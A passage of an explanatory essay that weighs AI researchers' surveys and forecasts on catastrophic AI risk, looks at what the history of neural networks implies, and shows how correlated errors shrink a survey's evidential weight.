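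O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as evidence that extinction gets too much attention, and object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future. Their result does not contradict the earlier one, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

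The newer survey is larger but probably less representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI and related subjects to an online archive, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4.3% of those invited.

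*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists who answer questions about AI every month. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

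People with a record of accurate forecasting have sometimes been much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, these "superforecasters" put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Nobody will know for decades which group was closer.

Researchers at the leading companies have become more openly concerned. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development.

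Opinion may be moving in the field as a whole too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023 only 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, but the questions differed, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

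A petition cannot show what share of researchers agree with it, because people choose whether to sign. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows the size of this self-selection effect in a survey of people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to nearly the same question about extinction was between 40% and 60%.

There is therefore no consensus about how large the risk is. The closest thing to one is the view, held by 70% of respondents in 2023, that society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

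### Whether current methods can reach general intelligence

Some researchers doubt that AI will become capable enough to be very dangerous any time soon. The survey most often cited for this view is in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by a panel of the field's main scientific society. Of the 475 researchers surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the respondents were academics and 53% were in North America.

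Press coverage misrepresented the result. The Decoder's headline narrowed it to language models, although the question was about current approaches in general. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, presented it as evidence that the industry was heading for a dead end. But a method can fall short of AGI and still be extremely useful or extremely dangerous. Readers of *Perceptrons* had similarly drawn too broad a conclusion from its results.

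AI has improved quickly at software since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the LEAP panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, already close to the year-end forecast.

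This does not refute the 76%. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects that agreement in about 2050 if it comes. Companies have also done more than scale up the methods of early 2025, so even if AGI arrived tomorrow, people could argue about whether those methods had produced it. But AI can keep gaining abilities quickly while that argument remains unsettled.

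### The argument from neural networks

The history of neural networks suggests a simple argument for discounting researchers who say that the risks are small:

1. For decades, most AI researchers misjudged the method that became the most important in their field.
2. People who make such a large mistake about their own subject are less reliable on closely related questions.
3. Many of them now say that AI poses little risk of catastrophe.
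4. Their reassurance therefore deserves less weight than the opinion of experts normally would.

People can also use this history to argue the opposite. LeCun thinks the industry is now following the crowd into language models. In his account, the lesson of the neural network years is to distrust the crowd's enthusiasm, and most of today's alarm is about language models. Someone who accepts this can conclude that the alarm is exaggerated.

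Both sides draw on real events. AI researchers underestimated neural networks, but in the same period many of them also overestimated symbolic AI. Newell and Simon, for example, promised machines within a decade that took far longer to arrive. The episode could mean that today's AGI sceptics are repeating the mistake of underrating what AI can do, or that believers in language models are repeating the mistake of overrating whichever method is in favour.

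The third premise is also weaker than it first appears, because only part of the field offers reassurance that outsiders could discount. A 5% chance of human extinction would be alarming in any other industry. Those offering reassurance include the 55% of respondents in 2023 who said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

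### Capabilities and consequences

The sceptics of the 1970s and 1990s were wrong about what neural networks could do. They did not forecast how successful networks would affect society, so there is no record of how well they could predict those effects.

For an AI catastrophe to happen, someone would have to build a sufficiently capable system, people would have to lose control of it or use it to do great harm, and governments and companies would have to fail to stop the damage in time. Machine-learning researchers know most about what AI systems can do. Some study how to control such systems, but few have special knowledge of how governments behave in an emergency. Grace and colleagues similarly warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

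The relevance of the neural-network episode therefore depends on why a particular researcher is reassuring about AI risk. If the researcher thinks AI will not become very capable for a long time, the history is directly relevant, because the field got that kind of judgement wrong. The history offers almost no guidance if the researcher expects engineers to find ways to control AI, or expects governments to step in after a smaller disaster, as some LEAP panellists did in 2026.

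### The ideas that stayed dead

Neural networks are famous because they succeeded after being dismissed. If a field dismisses 100 ideas and five later turn out to be good, its dismissals are right 95% of the time. But people write histories about the five, so a reader who knew only those histories would think the field was nearly always wrong.

Some ideas that neural network researchers favoured did not last, such as Rosenblatt's memory transfer between rats and the Canadian group's layer-by-layer training. To find out how often the field's dismissals are wrong, someone would have to list every idea that researchers rejected in, say, 1990 and check what became of each.

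Still, the seriousness of a field's mistakes matters as well as their number. For decades, the field dismissed the method now behind nearly all AI. Mistakes about catastrophe are also harder to correct. Dismissing neural networks probably delayed the breakthrough in computer vision by a few years, and researchers then changed their minds, which nobody could do after an extinction. If a field's dismissals are right 95% of the time, they are a good guide for a doctoral student choosing a four-year project, but they are not nearly reliable enough to rule out extinction.

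### How many opinions a survey contains

Researchers who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues are likely to err in the same direction. If so, a survey of 1,000 of them provides far less evidence than 1,000 independent opinions would.

Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own. A correlation of 0.2 between any two people's errors means that the shared part makes up 20% of the variance, the usual measure of how much errors vary. If one person's error has a variance of 1, averaging 1,000 answers shrinks the variance of the personal part from 0.8 to 0.0008, because individual mistakes cancel out. The shared part stays at 0.2 however many people answer, so the error of the average has a variance of 0.2008.

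If the errors of 1,000 respondents have a correlation of 0.2, their average is about as accurate as the average of five respondents with independent errors. In both cases, the variance of the average is about one-fifth that of a single respondent's error. In general, n respondents whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 2,778, the size of the 2023 survey, raises this figure only from 4.98 to 4.99.

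| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions in a survey of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

If one person is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, the average of 1,000 people whose errors are independent is typically wrong by about 0.3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is typically wrong by about 4.5 points. A poll's margin of error would still be tiny, because it covers only chance variation in who was sampled.

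Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk, because there is no correct answer yet to compare the estimates with. It could well be higher than 0.2 among people who had barely thought about the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers were asked the extinction question from the 2023 survey. These models learned from much of the same text, which probably included reports of the survey itself, so their agreement adds very little to what people had already written.

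The calculation applies equally to alarming and reassuring opinions. It reduces the weight of both the 76% who doubted that current methods would lead to AGI and the 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, who work for a handful of companies and talk to one another. If researchers followed one another on neural networks, that is a reason to trust counts of their opinions less on every question, but not to raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

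### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

One way round a herd is to listen to the people who once stood apart from it and turned out to be right. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who did so over neural networks, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists their estimates of the chance that AI leads to a catastrophe such as human extinction:

| Researcher | Estimate |
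|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% |

Hinton's lower figure is at least 1,000 times LeCun's. They may not all have been estimating the same event, since people use such estimates for anything from extinction to a permanent loss of power. But different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

All three were right about neural networks, so that record cannot show who is right about risk. They split two to one, or three to one if Ilya Sutskever of the ImageNet team, who has signed *Pacing the Frontier*, is included. But the count is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sutskever was Hinton's student, and Hinton and Bengio have worked closely together for decades. Their opinions are no more independent than those of other researchers who share a background.

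Their record does show that they can judge a learning method well and hold on to an unpopular opinion. Such persistence is useful to a field, but stubborn people persist with bad ideas as well as good ones. LeCun's dissent over language models is worth hearing, as Hinton's was in 1973, because he has worked on the problem himself and gives arguments that others can test.

LeCun's doubts about language models can't fully explain his low estimate of the risk, because his own company is trying to build the kind of system that he thinks could reach human-level intelligence. He must also believe that people will be able to control such a system. His real disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is therefore about control, and the success of convolutional networks doesn't support any of their views on that question.

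### What an error about capability implies

The argument from neural networks still gives a reason, though a fairly narrow one, to be wary when researchers say that AI will not be able to do something, especially if they have not tested the claim. This matters because some recent forecasts also seem to have been too cautious.

The evidence is mixed. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved much further. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, their median estimate in 2020 put AGI 50 years away. By February 2026 the estimate was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before. But in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that Grace's team had also asked about in 2016, which suggests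 that their first estimates were too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median 2025 forecast for a set of tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. These forecasters expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would match people at everything by 2030. The broader LEAP panel, which expects slower progress, may have been too cautious about software, since by early May AI had nearly reached the level the panel forecast for the end of 2026.

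Access to the systems also affects what researchers can know. Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Company staff can use models that outsiders have not seen, as LeCun's group could at Bell Labs, but they also have careers and shares that depend on AI being important. An outsider cannot tell from the difference in opinion alone whether it comes from company researchers' better information or their personal interests.

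The LEAP forecasts give a rough idea of how much this should change an estimate of the risk. Suppose an expert accepts the panel's medians of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and puts the chance of rapid progress at 25%. Ignoring everything in between, the expert's estimate of the risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the expert decides that researchers habitually underestimate AI and raises the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

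Even if this expert were certain that progress will be rapid, their estimate would rise only to 10%. An estimate much higher than that, or as low as LeCun's, would require an argument about whether people can control very capable AI, and the history of neural networks does not provide one.
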